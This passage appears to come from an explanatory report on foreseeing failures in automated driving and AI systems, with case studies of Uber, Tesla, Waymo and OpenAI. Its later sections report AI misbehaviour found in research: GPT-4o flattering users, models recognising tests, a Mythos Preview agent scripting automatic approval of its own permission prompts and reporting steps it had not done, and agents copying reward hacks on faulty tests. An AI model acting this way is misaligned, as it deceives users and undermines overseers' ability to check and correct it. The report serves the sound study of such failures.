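Only the operator faced criminal charges. In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney reviewed the evidence and found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable as a company. A grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed sum.

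Vasquez clearly behaved badly, and she was the last person who could have prevented the death. But the people who removed the second operator, switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking and did not watch the camera footage had more time to think about their decisions.

### The operational design domain

The makers of a driving system can narrow what they have to predict by choosing the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is designed to work. Engineers call these conditions its operational design domain. The US Department of Transportation introduced the term in its first policy on automated vehicles, in September 2016. The maker gives no assurance that the system will work outside this domain.

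Uber's domain in Tempe consisted of mapped routes, including the 11.2-mile loop on which Herzberg died. Uber allowed speeds of up to 45 mph and ruled out highways, heavy rain and snow. It did not restrict driving at night.

The software would not start unless the car was on a mapped route, so an operator could not use it elsewhere even by mistake. The operator was responsible for following the weather limits.

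The crash happened within all of these limits, so enforcing them more strictly would not have helped Herzberg. A domain describes where the designers intend a system to work, and they can be wrong about whether it works there. Uber had included streets where people might cross at any point in the dark, and its software was not ready for people doing so.

Tesla warned drivers in the owner's manual to use Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, only on highways and similar roads with restricted access, and to pay full attention while using it. The software still allowed drivers to switch it on elsewhere.

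A limit in a manual works only if the driver reads it, remembers it, recognises what kind of road she is on and chooses to obey. If the software enforces the limit, the driver doesn't have to do any of this. Software can misjudge a road too, and drivers may resent a system that won't turn on where it seems to work well. But a maker that relies on the manual is predicting that thousands of customers will follow it, and may have evidence that they don't.

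The NTSB had asked Tesla to enforce Autopilot's limits 19 months before the Key Largo crash. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot had driven into the side of a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. In September 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers add safeguards restricting automated control to the conditions it was designed for. It also asked them to find better ways of sensing whether a driver was paying attention and of alerting one who was not. Tesla had no legal duty to follow these recommendations.

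### The Key Largo crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home on Card Sound Road, a rural road with one lane in each direction. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the undisputed facts in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), where she decided which claims could go to trial.

McGee had switched on Autopilot, which combined Autosteer with a cruise control that kept its distance from cars ahead. Off the highway, the cruise control limited the car to 45 mph. McGee drove at 62 mph by pressing the accelerator, which overrode this limit but left Autosteer on. The dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake. About a minute later, he dropped his phone and reached down for it as the car approached a T-junction.

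The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but the car didn't sound an alarm or use its emergency brakes. It went through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck 22-year-old Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The crash killed her and seriously injured him.

McGee accepted most of the blame. He told the emergency operator that he had not been looking. He later testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that stopping for signs was his job. If he had looked up, he could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. Under the standard engineers use to classify automation, Autopilot was a "Level 2" system, which the driver must supervise at all times. Fortune (2025) quoted Tesla as saying that the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's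 Autopilot technology" and that a distracted driver had caused it.

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*, arguing that the company had designed Autopilot badly and failed to warn drivers properly. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), their main arguments about the design were that Tesla had failed to restrict Autopilot to its operational design domain and had not done enough to keep drivers attentive.

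The cruise control's speed limit supports the first theory. It applied only off the highway, so the software already distinguished the roads in Tesla's manual from other roads. Tesla used that distinction to slow the car down, but could have used it to disable Autosteer on the other roads.

The second theory rested on McGee's history. In the about three months he had owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts", which switch Autopilot off after repeated warnings about inattention. He often pulled over, put the car into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla's systems had recorded all of this, but the company had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

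Tesla's strongest argument was that Autopilot did not cause the crash. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that keeping Autopilot off Card Sound Road would not have stopped McGee from pressing the accelerator. He might have reached for his phone in any car, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. The plaintiffs replied that Autopilot contributed to the crash by making McGee feel that he could look away. They argued that he had become complacent and confused about what Autopilot could do, and McGee said he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

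Judge Bloom left that dispute to the jury. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that earlier suits had often come from Tesla drivers, one of whom had been drinking. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had never agreed to supervise Autopilot, so a warning to the driver could hardly settle what Tesla owed them.

### The missing data and the verdict

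The parties also disputed what had happened to the data and video that the car recorded around the moment of impact. The plaintiffs had asked for them, and Tesla said it did not have them. An expert hired by the plaintiffs then recovered data from the car's computer indicating that the car had sent the recording to Tesla soon after the crash. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing evidence. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly believed the data was not there.

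Whichever account is right, the company under scrutiny controlled the best evidence of what had happened, and bystanders who couldn't afford a forensic expert might never have seen it.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, according to Hoodline (2026), and Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that $19.5 million of this was for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

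The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which Florida law allows only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence. This brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial.

Juries do not explain their verdicts, so nobody can be sure how much weight the jurors gave to the roads, the strikeouts or the missing data. A Marquette University Law School commentator thought the jurors had accepted both theories of defective design.

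Tesla asked Judge Bloom to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. It argued, among other things, that references to statements by its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misled the jury. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026).

The case then moved to a federal appeals court. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to a 2026 report by the Chinese news site ifeng. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation and that Florida law caps them at three times the compensation. Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million.

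### Comparing the two crashes

| | Tempe, 2018 | Key Largo, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| What was foreseeable | People cross streets away from crosswalks, and operators with little to do stop watching. | Drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and look away. Tesla had records of McGee's inattention. |
| What was limited | Software kept the system on mapped routes. Uber also restricted its emergency braking. | The manual restricted Autosteer to highways, but the software did not. It capped the speed on other roads, and the driver could override the cap. |
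| What was logged | The system's detections and predictions, and video of the road and the operator. Uber gave investigators the data. | Warnings, speeds and detected objects. The plaintiffs had to recover some of the data themselves. |
| Who paid | Uber settled with the family. The operator received probation. | McGee settled. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, and the case went to appeal. |

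In both cases, human behaviour was the easiest thing to predict. Few people could have forecast that Uber's software would classify a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle in turn. But both companies relied on a person to correct the system's mistakes, and each could have found out that this person was not watching. Uber's video showed Vasquez's inattention, and Tesla's warning records showed McGee's. These records could have helped prevent an accident if somebody had used them beforehand to decide who should keep driving.

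This also weakens the defence that nobody could have predicted the crash. Negligence depends on whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, as the previous section explained, and a collision while the supervising human looks away is easy to foresee, whatever goes wrong in the software.

In the Tempe case, prosecutors had to decide separately whether Vasquez or Uber had committed a crime, and only Vasquez was convicted. The Florida jury could divide responsibility by percentage, so finding McGee mostly to blame did not excuse Tesla. Dividing responsibility seems fairer when a harm has many contributors, but it depends on somebody having the money and patience to sue. Benavides Leon's family filed their case in April 2021 and waited more than four years for a verdict.

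### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, runs cars without a human supervisor inside, in areas it has chosen. It owns all the cars and can change their software remotely, so it cannot blame customers for failing to follow instructions. Its trouble with school buses in 2025 and 2026 is therefore a good test of how well a company can foresee failures when it controls the fleet and closely records how its cars drive.

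American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until the children are clear. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, passing near children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

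Waymo explained the cause in a filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature did not cause this problem until a software release of 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on.

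As with the Ariane rocket, a function that had worked before failed when its surroundings changed, though here the change was in another part of the same software. An engineer reviewing the new prediction method might not have thought of the older feature. But stopping for a school bus is a basic rule of American driving, and a behavioural test could check it before every release without anyone having to guess what might go wrong. The filing does not mention whether Waymo ran such a test on the August release, or why the fault got through.

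The close recording did help Waymo find the fault. Its monitoring picked up an incident on 22 September, within about a week of the software's wide release. In October its engineers noticed that the cars were passing more school buses and traced the cause. The company installed a correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, and in December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles that it had already updated. It knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

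The incidents continued. By 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes using cameras on its buses. Its lawyers pointed out in a letter to Waymo, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that five of them came after the company's assurance on 5 November that updates were in place. In one of the five, a student was still in the road. Some of these cars may not yet have received the correction, since Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November.

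The district demanded that Waymo temporarily take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Four days later, an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo refused to suspend service, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), and said its recent corrections were sufficient.

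In early December the district lent Waymo seven school buses and a parking lot for four hours of tests with two of its cars. Two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and by mid-January the total had reached 24. Still, the rate had fallen from the average of 1.5 violations a week that the district reported in November. The next five violations occurred over about eight weeks, which included school holidays.

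One of the January incidents was caused by a human mistake that no parking-lot test of the cars would have revealed. On the morning of 12 January, a driverless Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant, a person Waymo employs to advise cars that need help, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus.

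The cause of this incident was new, but after a federal investigation, a recall and about two dozen reported violations in one city, Waymo could not describe another illegal pass as a kind of failure nobody had expected.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, wrote in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the company had made "at least two failed attempts" to correct the problem while continuing to put children in avoidable danger. Waymo defended itself by citing its overall record, and Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes its claim to have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 such violations a year. A fair comparison would need the number of violations per encounter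 with a stopped bus, which neither the 24 nor the 7,000 gives.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and most of the incidents the agency had identified occurred after Waymo said the correction was complete. That count may overstate the problem, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the correction, and even a much lower failure rate could produce more incidents over a longer period afterwards. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March, but police do not cite every violation.

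Waymo issued two more recalls the same month, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Days earlier, California had barred the company from the state's freeways, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026). The ban in effect narrowed Waymo's operational design domain from outside the company.

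Austin's school district had asked for a similar limit, based on the time of day. The January car passed the bus at about 7:55 in the morning, during the hours when the district wanted Waymo's vehicles off the road. A ban then would have prevented that incident without anyone having to predict whether the software or the remote assistant would be at fault. It would also have deprived Waymo and its passengers of about eight hours of service each school day. If the company's safety figures are right, the human drivers who replaced its cars might have injured more pedestrians.

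## A chatbot update that passed its tests: GPT-4o in April 2025

Waymo's recall filing left open whether the company had tested its August 2025 software around school buses. OpenAI has published far more about how it tested an update to its chatbot, ChatGPT, that went wrong in April 2025. The update changed GPT-4o, a language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to write replies) used in ChatGPT. It made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse, which raised concerns about their mental health. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week.

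OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use had made clear that the model was not behaving as the company wanted. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### How the update got through

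OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores come from several "reward signals", which cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

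Before the release, OpenAI tested the combined model in several ways.

| Kind of test | What it measured | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on fixed sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and chat | The results were generally good, and none of the tests tracked sycophancy. |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly whether a malicious user could get harmful help, and how the model answered questions on topics such as suicide | Sycophancy was not one of the harms they covered. |
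| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users who got the new version | The users seemed to like it. |
| Spot checks, or "vibe checks" | The impressions of experienced staff who spent time talking to the model | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the other results. |

OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn users' approval, so an A/B test that measured their approval was a weak check. If people enjoy flattery, a more flattering model will do better in such a test. OpenAI also admitted in its first account that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. Someone who is told that a poor business plan is brilliant may be pleased and click the thumbs-up, then lose money on the plan months later.

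The expert testers came closest to finding the fault, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because a few people had a bad feeling about it. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call".

That decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. Experienced testers probably have doubts about many updates, and a company that acted on every doubt would release very little. But OpenAI had good reason to look for this fault. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and the company was already researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not yet made any of that research part of its release tests. Perhaps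 nobody foresaw how the separate changes would combine, but OpenAI could have foreseen this kind of fault and tested for it.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence was the testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models before release. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, so it promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. These promises make a similar mistake harder to excuse, because a manager who overrules the testers can no longer say that only the numbers counted.

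The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first account "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem of a system outage. Neither account includes the test scores or identifies who made the decision, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the warnings were.

### What a clean test proves

OpenAI's tests failed to catch sycophancy because none of them measured it. The fault was common enough for users to notice within days, so the problem was not too few trials. When a fault is rare, however, even a test that measures it can miss it with too few trials.

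Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of its uses. It passes a single trial with probability 1 − *p*, so it passes *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, we can look for the value of *p* that would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

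| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | Up to 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Up to 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Up to 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Up to 1 |

The real failure rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero. But a developer that has run 3,000 trials without a failure and expects a million uses a day has not ruled out hundreds of failures a day. If they happen, the developer can hardly argue that its test gave no reason to expect them.

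The rule depends on assumptions that are easy to break. The trials must be independent, and 3,000 rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to 3,000. Someone must recognise a failure when it occurs. Most importantly, the trials must resemble the system's actual use, which they do not in novel conditions.

If 2% of real requests are of a kind the test left out, and the system fails on a tenth of them, its overall failure rate is at least 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 2,000 failures a day at a million daily uses. That is twice the supposed upper bound. Another 27,000 clean trials of the old kind would lower the calculated bound to 1 in 10,000 without preventing any failures. The delivery robot had the same problem, because more recordings of one crossing did not help predict what it would do at another.

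### Forecasting failures too rare to see

When trials do resemble real use, a developer can learn more from them than whether each one passed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts from the fact that a language model generates text partly at random, so the same prompt might get a refusal 999 times and harmful instructions once. A test that runs this prompt once will probably record a pass, although the prompt is much more dangerous than one that never gets harmful instructions.

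The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They measure this for every prompt in a small test and look at how quickly the highest values rise as the number of prompts grows. They then extend the trend to the far larger number of prompts expected after release.

To make the trend a straight line, the researchers convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, suggests that the highest score should often rise by about the same amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test.

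Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 100,000,000 chance of producing harmful instructions, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a 1 in 100 chance, and the worst of 100,000 will have a 1 in 10 chance. A developer would see no failures in a test of 1,000 prompts, but would have reason to expect some after release.

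In most of the experiments, the researchers used the model's own word probabilities to calculate how likely one particular harmful sentence was, because nobody could run a prompt hundreds of millions of times to measure such small chances.

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used small samples to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt would be in much larger ones. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time.

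They also tested whether models with different system prompts would choose answers that involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, which are those where the small test had found no system prompt that made the bad answer more likely than not.

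Small risks add up over many prompts. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful reply.

Jones and colleagues assume that the test and later use draw on the same mix of prompts, though they note that attackers may adapt to a model and users may put it to new purposes. Their method is therefore much more helpful for rare failures in familiar conditions than for failures in new conditions. Their largest simulated deployments were also only a thousand times the size of the test, while popular models answer billions of prompts a day.

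### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI now builds tests from real conversations so that they resemble real use. The researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then writes the next reply. Another AI model checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the rate of each kind becomes a forecast of its rate after release. If OpenAI releases the new model, the researchers compare these forecasts with the rates in its real conversations.

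The team finalised its GPT-5.4 forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although it had updated its method after the model's release. It also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models. It analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

The forecasts were best at predicting the direction of large changes. Forecasts made by replaying conversations were right about whether a rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's existing tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in 7. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

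For GPT-5.4, however, the method did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. One prediction was also far too low. The team had predicted that 1.7 replies in 100,000 would show "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum while presenting this as a search, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real ChatGPT. Changes in what users asked mattered less, and would have put the forecasts off by a factor of about 2.5 at most. That small effect is encouraging, but successive versions of one chatbot attract fairly similar questions. The researchers warn that the forecasts may not hold for a new model with quite different abilities. The method also cannot measure behaviour that occurs less often than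 about once in 200,000 messages.

Replayed conversations would have given the GPT-4o update plenty of chances to flatter users, but someone would still have had to look for the flattery. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) lists 19 kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI tracks. The list includes emotional reliance but does not name sycophancy, although a separate automated audit searches for kinds of misalignment that are not on the list. OpenAI also has AI models search past conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse. Flattery could easily escape that search because it tends to please people.

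These forecasts are useful for accountability because they are specific. If a company publishes the rates it expects before a release, regulators and journalists can check them afterwards. Outsiders do not have OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. On average, the forecasts were within about a factor of three of the real rates. But WildChat contains little work by agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and the errors for misbehaviour connected with agents were about 37 times larger than for the rest.

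### When a model recognises the test

Even a well-chosen test can mislead if the model behaves differently because it is being tested, and models can often recognise tests. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It classified only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests.

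A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently because of it. Anthropic examined whether it does more directly in Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected customers in April 2026. Researchers found patterns of activity inside the model that were related to recognising a test, suppressed them and ran the tests again. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports "modest increases" in some misbehaviour, chiefly helping with misuse and following harmful system prompts. The effects on deception and power-seeking were limited.

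Some of the model's good behaviour seemed to depend on noticing that it was in a test, though most did not. Anthropic has no direct evidence that this technique would reliably expose a model that behaved well only when tested. In about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026, *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*).

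Some test results have been too unreliable to use because the model recognised that it was being tested. Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation for not fully reporting how Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved in scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail and other crimes. The model's output often identified the scenarios as tests. Because they were all similar versions of only three stories, Anthropic suspected that the model also recognised them when its output didn't mention it, and adding more versions would not have fixed this.

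### What Anthropic found only in use

Anthropic had introduced a new safeguard for Mythos Preview. For 24 hours, only a small group could use the model while staff ran about a dozen sets of checks in parallel. They replayed a week of real coding requests from inside the company and tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They found some faults, including the model's tendency to report steps it had not carried out, but no evidence of consistent harmful goals. They recommended letting employees use the model as an agent.

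Anthropic later acknowledged that the most worrying behaviour "emerged only through subsequent monitored internal use". In one case, an early version started a second agent and wrote a script that pressed the approval key whenever that agent needed permission. Attempts to launch agents with too much freedom occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs, and clear dishonesty in less than 0.0002%.

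By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of 0.01% takes at least 30,000 trials without a failure, and ruling out 0.0002% takes at least 1.5 million. Another difficulty was that Anthropic's automated tester struggled to imitate very long working sessions, the kind that worried the company most. The short deadline also drew attention to the most blatant failures.

Anthropic wanted few people to use the model before it knew the model was safe, but a small group will not use a model in as many ways as a whole company does. This difficulty has no easy solution, so the first wide use of a new model is partly a test. Anthropic plans to repeat the 24-hour check, with rehearsals and more realistic tasks.

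Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that control of such models should depend less on tests before release and more on releasing them in stages and monitoring them in use. This would give a company a better chance of noticing what it failed to foresee. But the *Alignment Risk Update* concedes that reviewing a model's actions afterwards is unsuitable as protection against irreversible harm. Several incidents at Anthropic in 2026, described in a later section, show how long a review can take to find a problem.

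### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Companies increasingly deploy agents in teams but usually test them one at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments testing whether agents behave differently when they can see one another's work.

Each agent had to write a short program and check it against a set of tests. One test was faulty, so a correct program would fail it. Under the instructions, agents could not write code that merely produced the expected answers, and they had to stop and report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test. Agents could open a shared record of their teammates' programs, where each program was usually labelled accepted or rejected.

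Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. The figures below come from several of them.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| The task and a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| The same kind of cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
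| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

A developer who tested this model alone would expect about 70 cheats from 1,000 agents. If all the agents had seen an accepted cheat, there could be about 940. The rule of three does not apply here either, because it assumes that one failure does not make another more likely.

The sentence about acceptance made many agents cheat even when they worked alone, so teammates don't explain all of the increase. That apparently harmless sentence in the instructions raised the failure rate about sixfold, which shows that new conditions can cause failures without looking dramatic.

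Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat the label as permission, or they may learn how to pass from the teammate's program. Both probably play a part, since agents copied the same cheat much more often when the label was "accepted", but many still copied it when the label was "rejected".

These results may not hold for every team of agents. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, but none cheated when the agents moved on to a second problem. The results also depend heavily on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was shown an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. By the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper bound, it could still fail to report the test in up to about 1 in 28 trials.

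When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no label on the cheat, but 82% did if the record showed it as accepted. Vaid recommends that systems accept a program only after it has passed tests the agents cannot see, and that warnings reach the team before the program is accepted. Companies that run teams of agents can make both changes.

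## An experiment in predicting success on unfamiliar tasks

Even a carefully measured failure rate describes a whole population of uses, but someone about to give an AI system a particular task wants to know how it will do on that task. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhou and colleagues, describes six imaginary self-driving cars that all succeed 62.5% of the time but differ in how well a passenger could predict whether a single journey would succeed.

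Car A does worse as the road gets more winding, and car B does worse as the fog gets thicker. Cars C and D are affected by both, so predicting how well they will drive requires knowing both the road and the fog. No simple formula based on these two factors predicts when cars E and F fail, and there may be no pattern to find.

### Measuring unpredictability

Zhou and colleagues measure a system's unpredictability, *Q*, by how badly the best available predictor does. In the simplest case, where earlier journeys do not affect later ones, the definition is:

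*Q* = min E[*S*(*p̂*(*V* | *i*, *s*, *u*), *v*)], taken over every predictor *p̂* in *F*(*b*)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the car example |
|---|---|---|
| *i*, *s*, *u* | The task, the system and the user | A journey, a car and a passenger |
| *V*, *v* | The outcome of interest, and the value it turns out to have | 1 for a safe arrival, 0 for anything else |
| *p̂* | A predictor, which gives each outcome a probability | A rule that gives an 80% chance of arriving safely on a straight road |
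| *S* | A penalty for the gap between the prediction and the outcome | The Brier score, explained below |
| E | The average over tasks, users and outcomes, according to how often they occur | The average over the journeys people actually make |
| *F*(*b*) | The family of predictors that someone can use on a budget *b* of data, computing power or known facts | Simple formulas that use only one fact about the journey |
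| min | The lowest average penalty that any predictor in the family achieves | The penalty of the best such formula |

The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a perfect score is 0. Suppose an event has a 0.7 probability of happening, and the predictor correctly gives it 0.7. The penalty is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A predictor that always gave 0.9 would average 0.25, and one that always gave 1 would average 0.30. Nobody can average better than 0.21 without knowing more about the individual event, which is impossible if the event is truly random, like the toss of a biased coin.

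A passenger who knows only the 62.5% average would get an average penalty of about 0.234 for any of the six cars. Suppose car A succeeds on 95% of straight roads and 30% of winding ones, and half of all journeys are on each kind of road. A passenger who checks the map gives the right probability for each kind, which lowers the average penalty to about 0.129. For car F, checking the map might not lower the penalty.

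*Q* depends on *F*(*b*) as well as on the car. A fleet owner with a million recorded journeys might find a pattern in car F's failures that no passenger could. Calling a system unpredictable therefore makes little sense without naming the methods and the budget. A car that crashed on every journey would have a *Q* of zero, so Zhou and colleagues want developers to balance predictability against success.

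### The validity envelope

A system that fails often can still be useful if its users know when not to use it. Zhou and colleagues use the term "validity envelope" for the conditions in which a system is predicted to work acceptably. Formally, the envelope is the largest part of the expected uses in which the system's average success rate is above a chosen minimum and the predictor's average error is below a chosen maximum.

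Suppose the owner of car A wants at least 90% success and a Brier score of at most 0.1. The car meets both requirements on straight roads, with 95% success and a score of about 0.048. It falls short on winding roads, so it should refuse those trips or hand them to a human driver.

The formal definition has a weakness because both limits apply to averages. The envelope could include one winding journey for every 12 straight ones and still reach 90% on average, even though passengers on the winding roads would have only a 30% chance of arriving safely. A careful owner would apply the minimum to each kind of journey separately.

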